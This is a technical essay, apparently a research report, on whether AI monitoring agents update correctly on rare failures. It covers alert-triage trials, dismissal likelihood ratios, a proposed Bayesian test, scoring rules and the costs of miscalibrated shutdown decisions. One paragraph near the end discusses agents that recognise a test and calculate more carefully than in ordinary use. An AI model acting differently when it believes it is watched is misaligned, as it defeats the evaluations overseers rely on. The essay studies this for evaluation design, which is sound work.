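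Wei and colleagues tested agents on alerts from real companies. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2% for a team of specialised agents and 24.9% for a single agent with tools. If "false-positive rate" has its usual meaning, the share of harmless alerts that were escalated, then an escalation by the team has a likelihood ratio of at most 7. If 1 in 1,000 alerts were an attack, fewer than 1% of the alerts the team escalated would be attacks.

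An agent whose escalations are right 8% of the time can still be useful. If AIDA handled 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them attacks, it would escalate about 127 and miss one attack every three days. But an agent that updated correctly would report a probability of about 8% for the alerts it escalated. An agent that learned from the benchmark to be 95% sure of its escalations would be badly overconfident in the field, even though it could still tell attacks from harmless activity as well as before.

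Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second set of logs, in which 5.9% of 337 alerts came from attacks. Based on the rates from the first set, 84% of AIDA's escalations should have been real. In fact, 90% were (19 of 21), so the rates carried over reasonably well. But both sets come from the same family of recordings, and 5.9% is still far above 1 in 1,000.

The makeup of the main sample is a more serious reason to doubt that the rates would hold in the field. Two detection rules, both triggered by web-server errors, produced 220 of its 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have done better than AIDA, missing five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. On a busy public website, ordinary visitors also cause such errors. AIDA's false-positive rate of 1.2% comes mostly from other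 kinds of alerts, such as successful logins, so it is weak evidence of how often AIDA would escalate a harmless web-server error.

### A "benign" verdict with little weight

A dismissal also has a likelihood ratio. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate it for two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4. The tests used a simulated company network modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems.

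Over a day and a half, conventional software combined suspicious signals into 114 alerts, 49 of which were false. A model then read each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and devices involved. If the model answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms closed | 45 of 49 (92%) | 44 of 49 (90%) |
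| Alerts showing an attack closed | 31 of 59 (53%) | 21 of 59 (36%) |
| Likelihood ratio of "benign" | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |

The likelihood ratio here is the rate at which the model closed false alarms divided by the rate at which it closed alerts showing an attack. The model closed 90% of false alarms, but its verdict of "benign" only about doubles the odds that an alert is harmless. A dismissal by AIDA multiplies those odds by about 32.

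The models' stated confidence was also too high for this setting. Flash-lite closed 76 of the alerts in the table, but only 59% of those it closed were harmless, compared with 68% for Gemini 4. Part of the problem may be the models' prior. More than half of the alerts were real, and Canale notes that the simulation contains far more attacks than a real company would face. A model with a prior that most alerts are false, as they are in ordinary security work, would close too many here even if it updated correctly on the evidence.

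The weak verdicts would be much harder to notice at a realistic attack rate. If 1 in 1,000 alerts came from a real attack and the closure rates stayed the same, more than 99.9% of the closed alerts would be harmless. A manager who checked a few hundred of them would probably find no mistakes, even though the model was closing a third to a half of the attack alerts.

A stricter rule helped somewhat. Canale let flash-lite close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the conventional software had not rated the risk at 0.9 or higher. Under this rule, flash-lite closed 17 of the 59 attack alerts instead of 31, and the likelihood ratio of a closure rose to 2.7, but there were 4.6 more false alarms a day.

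Canale's full system used better detection software and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated worlds, 102 of the 127 attacks it detected reached an analyst regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. In three new worlds, it lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision. If a rare fault produces only one alarm, there is no second alert to make up for wrongly closing the first.

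Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on past alerts and tested it on kinds of attack it had not seen in training. After one round of training on correct answers, it closed 36% of the alerts from these attacks. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, raised this to between 43% and 86% in six runs. Adding a second round of training on correct answers, instead of reinforcement learning, lowered it to 13%. An agent's record on familiar failures may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle rare ones, which are often new.

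### Poor search or poor updating?

An agent that misses an attack may have misjudged the evidence or never found it. The triage trials mostly measure these two failures together.

Search explains part of the difference between approaches in ALERT-BENCH. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79, so they did about equally well when they had records to read. ReAct missed more attacks overall largely because its searches found nothing more often. AIDA's only miss in the second set of logs was also a search failure. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attack and found only the original alert, and the other two agents accepted the result.

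But empty searches account for only 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts across the five approaches. If the agents had caught all of those, they would still have missed 35% of attack alerts. In the remaining misses, the agents had found at least one record, but the records may have been irrelevant, so even these misses aren't clear evidence of poor updating.

A study of root-cause analysis, which looks for the fault behind a set of alerts, comes closer to separating the two. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) put all the alerts from a fault into the prompt, so the models didn't have to find them. Six open-weight models had to name the faulty component and the type of fault, and could give three answers. The study covers 48,000 runs on faults in two online applications.

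The models did badly even when they were given the alerts. The best one overall, Qwen 3 32B, included the right answer among its three answers in up to 36% of cases for the smaller application and 9% for the larger one. Guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%. Agents that could look up how the components were connected generally did no better than models that were given the full map at the start.

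GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the transcripts for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One was "failure to update belief", in which a model keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it. Another was anchoring, in which a model settles on one explanation too early and neglects the others. When either was present, correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common. This doesn't prove that poor updating caused the wrong answers, because a difficult case could cause both.

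Riddell and colleagues also found that models often did better without the alerts from traces, which are records of a request's path through the system. Extra evidence doesn't make a model less accurate on average if it updates correctly, so these models apparently gave the trace alerts too much weight or overlooked better evidence when those alerts were included.

These results apply to fairly old open-weight models. Every case contained a real fault, so the models only had to work out what had failed. A model could be poor at that and still judge correctly that most alarms are false.

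## How can updating on rare failures be tested directly?

The triage trials test search and updating together, and their cases contain far more failures than a real monitor would encounter. A direct test would give the agent all the evidence, including its strength, and compare the agent's answer with the reference posterior. No published test of language models seems to do this for priors below 1%, apart from single textbook questions.

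The closest tests stop well short of that range. The lowest prior in *DIAG* is 1%, in one problem about defective items. Yamin and colleagues spread their medical cases over 20 equal bands of probability, so 4% and 1 in 100,000 fall in the same band. They also left out any combination of patient features with fewer than 100 patients, which is sensible for heart disease, but 100 patients are too few to establish a rate of 1 in 1,000.

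The test proposed here adapts the bags of chips and the cab problem to an agent on watch. Nobody has run it.

### What the tester varies

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of a fault | 1 in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of a report | 2, 10, 100 and 1,000, for a fault or against one |
| Source of the prior | Stated in the prompt, or learned from a log |
| Number of reports | One, two independent ones, or one and its copy |
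| Position of the reports | Early or late in a long session |
| How the agent answers | At once, after reasoning, or with reasoning and code |

The full set has 1,440 combinations. Each conversation would use a different invented system, as in ProteinWorld, so the agent can't rely on memory. The numbers should also be slightly off from round values, such as 1 in 870 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The rarest cases test whether an agent can see a strong alarm and still conclude that a fault is unlikely. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, calculates that an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 to raise the probability of an event from 1% to 50%. For a fault with a prior of 1 in 100,000, the required ratio is 99,999. The strongest alarm in the test raises the probability of such a fault to only 1%, while two independent alarms of that strength raise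 it to 91%.

The tester should use detectors that have the same likelihood ratio but different alarm rates. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) explains why this matters when people learn from records. It is easy to count how often an alarm accompanies a fault, but a monitor needs to know how often a fault accompanies an alarm. To convert the first rate to the second, the agent must multiply by how common faults are and divide by how common alarms are. Suppose faults have a prior of 1 in 1,000. One detector goes off in 90% of windows with a fault and 0.9% of windows without one, and a second detector goes off in 9% and 0.09%. Both have a likelihood ratio of 100, so the probability of a fault after an alarm is 9% for each. An agent that forgets to divide would answer 0.09% for the first detector and 0.009% for the second. If the test used only the first detector, the agent would seem to have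 ignored the alarm, because 0.09% is close to the prior of 0.1%.

Having the agent learn the prior from a log is harder to arrange. A log with 20 faults is long enough that the choice of Beta prior hardly matters, since changing a from 1 to 0.1 changes the estimated rate by less than 5%. But for a fault that occurs once in 100,000 entries, such a log would have 2 million entries. An agent that can't run code could do this part of the test only for the two most common faults, with logs of 200 and 2,000 entries.

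The tester should also ask, in a separate conversation, what fault rate the agent found in the log. A model could fail the log condition because it miscounted the faults, even if it would have updated correctly on the right count. Li and colleagues gave three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters a list of 64 coin tosses and asked how many heads to expect in the next 100. Raising the share of heads in the list by 10 percentage points raised the answers by only 0.2 to 3 points. The models responded much more to a stated rate. When a reasoning step first stated the number of heads, the answer followed that number even if it was wrong.

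To test copied reports, the tester would state in the prompt that the second tool forwards what it receives from the first. In a harder version, this information would appear only in the second tool's settings, where the agent would have to look it up. To vary the report's position, the tester would put routine lines before or after it and tell the agent that these lines are equally common with and without a fault, so the correct answer stays the same.

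### A fine scale and an action with a price

With one report, the correct answers range from 99% to about 1 in 100 million. Whole percentages can't express most of that range, so the tester could instead ask, "In how many of 100 million windows like this one would you expect a fault?"

In a separate conversation, the agent would get the same evidence and decide whether to wake an engineer. The prompt would say how much worse a missed fault is than a needless call. If it is k times as bad, waking the engineer is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 1/(k + 1). The tester can repeat the question with different values of k to find where the agent's decision changes. An agent that acts when k is 30 but not when it is 10 behaves as if the probability is between 3% and 9%. If the same agent states a probability of 0.1%, its decisions are inconsistent with its stated belief.

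### Fitting the two weights

The tester can then estimate the evidence weight c and the prior weight d by fitting the Grether regression to all the answers. The regression should include a constant to measure any general lean towards "fault" or "no fault". The constant is 0 for a correct updater. For example, if an agent updates correctly but always starts from prior odds ten times too high, the constant is 2.3, the natural log of 10. Without the constant, this error would look like base-rate neglect, because nearly all the priors are far below 50%.

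In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) estimated a prior weight for language models on ordinary questions. They measured the probabilities a model gave to different answers to arithmetic problems before and after it saw an answer from a tool or a user. The prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models they report, and it was lower when the answer came from a tool than when the same answer came from a user. A test for monitors should therefore present its evidence as tool output. These priors were the models' own leanings towards an answer, so the results don't show how models treat a stated failure rate.

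A test needs both the prior weight and the evidence weight because *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) notes that people can update too much either by underweighting the prior or by overreacting to the evidence. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) found both errors in one experiment with people, who gave the prior a weight of 0.68 and the evidence a weight of 2.20.

The prior and the evidence must vary independently, which a tester can ensure by crossing every prior with every likelihood ratio. A tester might instead pair rare faults with strong alarms, keeping the correct answer close to 50% so that every alarm is worth thinking about. The log likelihood ratio then nearly cancels the prior log-odds in every question, so any agent that weights the two equally gives approximately the right answer. An agent with c = d = 0.3 would seem to update correctly, as would one that answered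 50% without reading the question.

A single value of c may also hide how c varies with the evidence. If models misjudge the strength of evidence in the way Augenblick and colleagues found that people do, c would fall from about 0.96 at a likelihood ratio of 2 to 0.55 at a ratio of 1,000. The tester should therefore estimate c separately for each strength of evidence, and for evidence that supports a fault and evidence against one.

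The regression should use the prior given in the prompt. If it used a prior reported by the agent instead, any random variation in the agent's replies would make d too low. For example, if a tenth of the variation in the measured priors is noise, a correct updater gets a d of 0.9. Akke and colleagues corrected the same problem in the Martingale Score.

The regression needs few answers. Ten invented systems for each of the 40 combinations of prior and likelihood ratio give 400 answers. If these scatter around the agent's usual response by about 1 in log-odds, the standard errors are roughly 0.01 for c and 0.02 for d. Before using the analysis on a model, the tester should run it on simulated answers with known errors. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* gives formulas for several human errors that would be useful here, including correlation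 neglect (treating related signals as independent).

### Zeros and rounding

The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so a single answer of either value makes the regression impossible. This problem is common, and Vitali and Banaji encountered it in nearly all of their trials.

Researchers often replace an answer of 0% with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. Filbry and colleagues used one in a million. Using one in 100 million would lower that answer by another 4.6 log-odds in a regression, which is as large as the shift from one alarm from the payment service's detector. Dropping the zeros is no better, because it removes the agent's most extreme answers. A censored regression makes fewer assumptions, because it treats a zero only as "below the smallest number on the scale". The tester should also report how often the agent answers 0% or 100%.

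Changing how the question is asked can prevent some of these answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 combinations of models and settings on everyday inferences, such as whether it has rained. Asking for five possible probabilities with a weight for each, and averaging them, reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most cases it also made the updates smaller, by up to 13.7 points.

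Averaging probabilities also causes a problem for rare events, because the largest number dominates. If an agent gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, the average is 0.29%, but the median is 0.1%. For rare failures, the tester should take the median or average the log-odds.

Rounding is harder to notice than zeros. Suppose an agent updates perfectly but answers in whole percentages from 1% to 99%. After one report in each of the 40 combinations, 28 of its 40 answers are 1%, the lowest number it uses, and the regression gives c = 0.32 and d = 0.34. From those values alone, a tester would wrongly conclude that the agent was both very conservative and prone to base-rate neglect. The finer scale should prevent most of this, but a tester should still look for answers that cluster on a few round numbers.

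### How to score a rare probability

The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose the true probability of a fault is 0.1% and an agent says 1%. Its expected score is worse than that of the correct answer by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008.

A score that depends only on the difference between the stated and true probabilities penalizes saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% as much as saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%. A tenfold error about rare events would therefore barely change an average score over rare and common events.

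The Brier score can also rank two wrong forecasts in an odd order. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, where a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson concludes that forecasters should stop using the score.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that the Brier score is proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. They also find that a forecast of zero always has a better expected score than one that is more than twice the true probability, which is a serious drawback in a test of rare failures. They argue that the choice of score should depend on the task.

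The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. The table shows the expected loss for four wrong answers when the true probability is 0.1%. The last column compares each answer directly with the reference posterior.

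| Answer | Cost in Brier score | Cost in log score | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 | +2.3 |
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.10 | +4.7 |

The log score makes tenfold errors easier to see, but it still penalizes an overestimate about five times as much as an underestimate of the same size. A tester who is more worried about missed faults would want a score that penalizes underestimates more.

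Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed a score in which the user can set this balance. For a true probability q and an answer p, the cost is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small number ε keeps the loss for an estimate of zero finite, and the exponent α sets how much errors near zero matter. If ε is negligible, α = 0 gives half the Brier loss, α = 1.5 gives equal losses for tenfold errors in either direction, and α = 2 gives a tenfold underestimate nearly five times the loss of a tenfold overestimate. To compare events of different rarity, each loss is also multiplied by a power of q so that the more common events don't dominate the average.

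The choice of score can change which model looks best. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) graded the same epidemic forecasts in two ways. More capable models did better on the Brier score for a single, conventional threshold, but worse on a score that included the chance of very large outbreaks.

The simplest measure in the proposed test is the error in the agent's log-odds. The tester already knows the reference posterior, so they don't need to simulate outcomes and wait for a rare fault. The sign of the error shows whether the agent overestimated or underestimated the probability of a fault, and an error of 2.3 means the odds are wrong by a factor of about ten, however rare the fault is.

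The square of this error is unsuitable as a training objective, though, because it isn't a proper scoring rule. If an agent considers 0.1% and 10% equally likely to be the right figure, its honest answer is 5%, but it would minimise its expected squared error by answering about 1%. Parulekar and Liu's score is safer for training.

### One case with simulated answers

Suppose a prompt describes an invented cooling system in which the prior probability of a fault is 1 in 10,000. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 100 goes off, so the correct probability of a fault is now 1%. In ten conversations, a simulated agent that answers immediately gives 0%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 12%, 12%, 15% and 20%. The median is 10%, an error of +2.4 in log-odds. The median is useful here because the one answer of 0% would make the average log-odds infinite.

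The error could have at least three causes, and this one case isn't enough to tell them apart. The agent may have given the base rate too little weight (d = 0.74) or the alarm too much (c = 1.52). Or it may have weighted both correctly but started from prior odds 11 times too high. The table shows what each explanation predicts for two other cases.

| Case | Correct answer | Underweights the base rate | Overweights the alarm | Starts from a prior that is too high |
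|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 in 10,000, one alarm | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Prior 1 in 10,000, two independent alarms | 50% | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Prior 1 in 10, one alarm | 92% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

If the median answers in the other two cases are 92% and 95%, the agent underweights the base rate. A fine scale also matters near 100%, because answers of 95% and 99% are only four percentage points apart but differ by about 1.65 in log-odds.

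The tester would then repeat the first case, once letting the agent reason before it answers and once letting it write code. If the answer drops to 1%, the agent can do the calculation but doesn't when it answers immediately. If the answer stays at 10% with code, the program should show which numbers the agent entered, and so whether it misread the prior or the alarm rates. When a second alarm is only a copy of the first, the correct answer is still 1%. If the agent's answer rises from 10% to 92%, it has counted the copy as new evidence.

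The agent's decision whether to wake an engineer can confirm the result. If a missed fault is 30 times as bad as a needless call, the agent should wake the engineer when the probability of a fault is 10%, but not when it is 1%. If the agent gives a 10% probability and doesn't wake the engineer, the tester should check whether it misunderstood how bad each error is or acted on a lower probability than it stated.

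### Why not use real failures?

Real failures would make the test more realistic, but collecting them takes many runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a model trained to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The model failed if it wrote an ordinary comparison instead. It typically didn't fail in 2,000 runs, but by the rule of three, that shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.15%. Measuring the failure rates before and after training took a few hundred thousand runs.

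The number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate is inversely proportional to the rate. An estimate with a standard error of 20% of the rate takes about 25 failures, which means about 25,000 runs at 1 in 1,000 and 2.5 million at 1 in 100,000. The tester would also need real failures to measure the detector's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. If it caught all five failures on record, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55% (one-sided 95% confidence bound).

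ALE reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common. It compares the model's token probabilities before and after safety training and shifts them back toward their earlier values until failures are frequent enough to count. It then extrapolates to estimate the failure rate without this shift. With batches of about 1,000 labelled runs, 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

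That is accurate enough for many safety decisions, but it would make a test of updating less precise, because a threefold error in the prior shifts the reference posterior by 1.1 in log-odds, about half the error of the simulated agent above. ALE also works only for failures of a language model whose token probabilities are available before and after training. The amplified model may also fail in different ways from the original. For some longer programs, it produced few or none of the original model's failures, so a detector's performance on amplified failures might not apply to real ones.

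A tester could still use a few well-documented real incidents to check that agents behave roughly the same way outside the invented systems, but there would be too few incidents to fit c and d.

### What the test can't settle

People can reasonably disagree about the likelihoods in a real log. Two engineers' estimates of how often a timeout appears in normal service may differ by a factor of ten, and neither engineer may know whether two warnings share a cause. The proposed test avoids this by giving the agent the numbers. A good result therefore shows that an agent can use correct rates, but not whether it can estimate them.

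The results may also depend on the wording. In Jhang's experiment, models changed their answers by 16 to 29 percentage points on average when new information began with "Here is something else you learned". When it began with "Someone said that", the change was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 combinations. The smaller change may be reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence, but it would be a mistake in a test that states the likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues found a larger effect from two questions that have the same correct answer. New coin tosses didn't change the model's answer to one question, while for the other, the rate in the prompt had the same weight as 54 tosses. Each case therefore needs several wordings, and the tester should report how much c and d vary between them.

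An agent may also realise that it is being tested, and might then calculate more carefully than it would in ordinary use, much as Li and Rui's models used Bayes' rule when prompted to "compute". A partial check is to put the same evidence in a long, ordinary monitoring session and record only what the agent does.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can look biased even if it updates correctly. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the scenario is a test, and that half of all test scenarios contain a fault. Its actual prior is about 5% whether the prompt gives a prior of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and 14% if the prompt gives 1 in 10. Across the five priors, the regression would give a d of about 0.1, although the agent's reasoning is correct. To detect this, the tester can show the agent the scenario without any alarm and ask for the probability of a fault. If the answer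 is far above the stated prior, a low d isn't good evidence that the agent updates badly.

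## What do wrong updates cost a safety-critical monitor, and what reduces them?

A wrong probability does harm only if somebody acts on it. The harm from an error in c or d therefore depends on the probability at which the monitor should act, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When to shut down

Suppose an agent watches a pump in a chemical plant and can shut it down. A needless shutdown costs F. Leaving the pump running through a real fault costs M more than stopping it would. If the probability of a fault is p, shutting down costs (1 − p) × F on average and carrying on costs p × M. Shutting down is cheaper when

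p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If F is $10,000 and M is $1 million, the threshold is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. If the probability of failure is just above that, the agent should stop the pump, even though about 99 in 100 such shutdowns will be unnecessary.

Say the pump develops a fault in 1 of every 100,000 five-minute windows, or about once a year. Its detectors have the same error rates as the payment service's, so each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99.

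| Evidence | Correct probability | Correct action | Mistaken monitor | Its probability | Its action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | Carry on | d = 0.5 | 24% | Shut down |
| Two independent alarms | 9% | Shut down | c = 0.5 | 0.1% | Carry on |

With d = 0.5, the monitor in effect takes the square root of the prior odds, which raises them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 316 before the monitor updates on the alarm. With c = 0.5, it takes the square root of the likelihood ratio, so two alarms shift the odds only as much as one should.

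The needless shutdown wastes about $9,000 on average, and ignoring the double alarm wastes about $80,000. But single false alarms are a hundred times as common as double ones. Over 100,000 windows, the expected costs are:

| Monitor | Needless shutdowns | Faults missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, correct updating | 0 | 1 | $1 million |
| One detector, d = 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | $10 million |
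| Two detectors, correct updating | 10 | 0.02 | $0.12 million |
| Two detectors, c = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | $1 million |

A correct updater with one detector never shuts the pump down, because no single alarm is strong enough to justify a shutdown, so it does no better than it would with no detector. Adding a second detector makes the updater useful, but the monitor with c = 0.5 loses that benefit.

### When a wrong belief costs nothing

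An error changes the monitor's decision only if it moves the belief across the shutdown threshold. The threshold is −4.6 in log-odds, and the correct answers are −6.9 after one alarm and −2.3 after two, so in either case the monitor's odds can be wrong by a factor of almost ten without changing the decision. If c is correct, the monitor shuts down needlessly after one alarm only when d is below 0.80. If d is correct, it ignores the double alarm only when c is below 0.75.

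Even d = 0.5 does no harm if the monitor reads both detectors before it acts. After two alarms, it estimates the probability of a fault at 97% instead of 9%, and correctly shuts down. If only one detector goes off, the two signals cancel, and the monitor estimates 0.3% instead of 0.001%, and correctly carries on.

A cheap test can make bad updating matter less. Suppose that for $500 an engineer can find out for certain whether the pump is faulty, in time to stop it. Testing is better than carrying on if the probability of a fault is above 0.05%, and better than shutting down immediately if it is below 95%. Both mistaken monitors in the first table would order the test, and so would a monitor that updated correctly. But testing after every alarm from one detector would cost about $500,000 a year, half the cost of the fault the test is meant to catch.

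Two errors can also cancel each other out. Sun and colleagues split the cost of a bad decision into the part due to the stated belief and the part due to acting inconsistently with it. If a monitor reports 24% after one alarm but leaves the pump running, the belief accounts for a loss of $9,000 and the inconsistent action for a gain of $9,000. The total is zero, so a tester who checks only the action would see nothing wrong, but an operator who reads the 24% might still shut the plant down.

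### A flagged building

In *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, Plevris (2024) imagines a city where drones photograph buildings and software flags the ones that look damaged. One building in 1,000 has a structural defect. The software flags 98% of damaged buildings and 5% of intact ones. Out of 100,000 buildings, it flags 98 damaged ones and 4,995 intact ones, so a flagged building has a 1.9% chance of being damaged.

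As at Axelsson's site, the false-positive rate matters most. Catching every damaged building would raise the share of correct flags to only 1.96%. Plevris derives a formula for the false-positive rate needed to reach a given precision. By that formula, for 90% of flags in this city to be correct, the software could flag at most about 1 in 9,000 intact buildings.

Plevris concludes that a 1.9% chance of damage has practically no value to a decision maker, which seems too harsh. By the threshold rule, inspecting a flagged building is worthwhile if the inspection costs less than about a fiftieth as much as an undiscovered defect. The flags cut the inspectors' list from 100,000 buildings to 5,093 and miss only two damaged ones, though they wouldn't justify evacuating every building on the list.

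Plevris recommends matching the response to the risk, with a lower threshold for a bridge than for a less critical structure, and confirming a flag by another method such as ultrasound. Another suggestion is to act only when the software's confidence is high, for example 95%, but that score can contain the same mistake. Software trained on equal numbers of damaged and intact buildings has in effect learned a 50% prior, so a score of 95% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. In this city, that again means a 1.9% chance of damage.

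### An agent on call at Google

Some companies already let agents act on alarms. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that is the first to respond to alerts about Google's services. It investigates the alert, chooses a fix, and waits to see whether the alert clears. It has run on thousands of incidents. An engineer must approve its fixes for critical operations, but it handles minor incidents alone.

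Google gives no false-alarm or miss rates for AI Operator, so we can't tell from the deployment how well the agent updates. Google's nightly tests use recent real incidents, which can show whether an agent finds the right fix once something has failed. A monitor also needs tests on alerts where nothing has failed. Google also has a simpler tool that only suggests a likely cause to the engineer. In a controlled comparison, engineers using it brought incidents under control 10% faster.

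Google's safeguards mostly reduce the harm from a wrong action. A separate program carries out the agent's fix after doing a trial run and checking, for instance, that the remaining servers have enough capacity. Engineers can also stop all the agents' actions at once. If similar safeguards cut the cost of a needless pump shutdown from $10,000 to $100, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, and a single alarm would justify stopping the pump.

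The right threshold can also change during the day. Taking a group of servers out of service may be harmless at a quiet hour but dangerous when traffic in the region peaks. Google's program therefore assesses the risk at the time of each action and asks a person for approval when the risk is high. The agent's probability of a fault should be the same at both times.

### Ten copies of one model

A plant might run several agents and stop the pump only when they agree. Agreement is strong evidence if the agents make unrelated mistakes. But copies of one model have the same training, so a log line that misleads one copy will often mislead the others.

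Suppose each copy raises a false alarm in 1% of normal windows, and half of these false alarms come from log lines that trigger a false alarm in every copy. All the copies will then raise a false alarm together in at least 0.5% of normal windows, however many copies there are. Their unanimous alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 200, which puts the probability of a fault in the pump at 0.2% at most. If two independent detectors both raise an alarm, the combined likelihood ratio is 9,801 and the probability is 9%. Someone who treated ten agreeing copies as independent would be practically certain of a fault.

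Shared blind spots limit detection in the same way. If each copy misses 1% of faults, and half of those are faults that every copy misses, then adding copies can't reduce the miss rate below 0.5%.

In the alert-triage trial by Tsegai and colleagues, a majority vote over three runs of one agent caught slightly fewer attacks than a single run, which fits this argument.

Google isolates the agent that writes a program from the agent that tests or reviews it, so that one agent's bias doesn't carry over to the other. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how well this works. Isolation stops the reviewer from copying the writer's reasoning, but two isolated copies of a model can still make the same mistake. Detectors that measure different things are safer. For buildings, Plevris suggests combining cameras, which detect surface cracks, with vibration or acoustic sensors, which can detect internal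 damage.

An operator can measure shared false alarms without waiting for a real fault. If each of two agents raises a false alarm in 1% of normal windows, and their false alarms are independent, both should raise one in about 1 of 10,000 normal windows. If half of their false alarms are shared, both will raise one in about 50 of 10,000.

### A person reviews the alarm

A human reviewer can add an error of their own. Suppose the agent correctly reports a 0.1% chance of a fault after one alarm, and the reviewer has d = 0.5. If the reviewer treats 0.1% as the prior and then learns nothing new, their estimate drifts to 3%, which is above the threshold. The reviewer stops the pump although the agent was right. (This assumes base-rate neglect without any new evidence, which may be rare.)

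The agent's errors can also change what the reviewer believes over time. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 lay people to decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing advice from software. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Each participant used two versions of the software, for 60 patients each. One version was trained on equal numbers of each disease, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. The researchers selected patients so that both versions were right half the time.

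The skewed advice doubled the odds that people chose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced advice. As they worked through the patients, people using the skewed version also chose dengue more often before they saw the advice for each one.

This happened even though people had little trust in the skewed version. When their first answer was wrong and its advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced version. They seem to have picked up an exaggerated sense of how common dengue was from the skewed version while rejecting much of its advice on individual patients. An operator who works with an agent that warns too often might likewise learn to ignore good warnings and still come to overestimate how common faults are.

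At first, people chose dengue over a cold at odds of 0.63 to 1, which is far too high for such a rare disease when the symptoms were not specific to it. Von Felten and colleagues still conclude that people did not initially neglect dengue's base rate, because they chose it less often than a cold. The drift over time is less certain than the other results because the researchers added that analysis after registering their plan. The software was a conventional classifier, and nobody has shown that a language model has the same effect on trained operators.

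### Training on a Bayesian program's guesses

Reasoning and code remove most calculation errors when the prompt gives the rates. Stating the failure rate in the prompt is easy, but Gupta and colleagues found that examples in a prompt outweigh a stated rate, and a monitor's log is a long list of examples. Another approach is to train the model to update better.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The model had to infer how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. There were 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program started by treating all 624 as equally likely and, after each round, ruled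 out those who would have preferred a different flight.

The researchers trained one version of each model on the flights the users chose, and another on the program's recommendations, including its wrong ones. The table shows how often each version picked the right flight after five rounds. Random guessing scores 33%, and the program scored 81%.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
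|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model learns more from the program's wrong guesses than from right answers. Early in a conversation, nobody can work out the right answer from the evidence, but the program's guess always follows from what the user has done so far. A model that imitates the program therefore has to learn how evidence should change a recommendation.

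The skill partly carried over to tasks that were not in the training. Gemma's score rose from 37% to 66% on hotels, and from 54% to 73% on shopping with real product descriptions, a task for which a Bayesian program would be hard to write.

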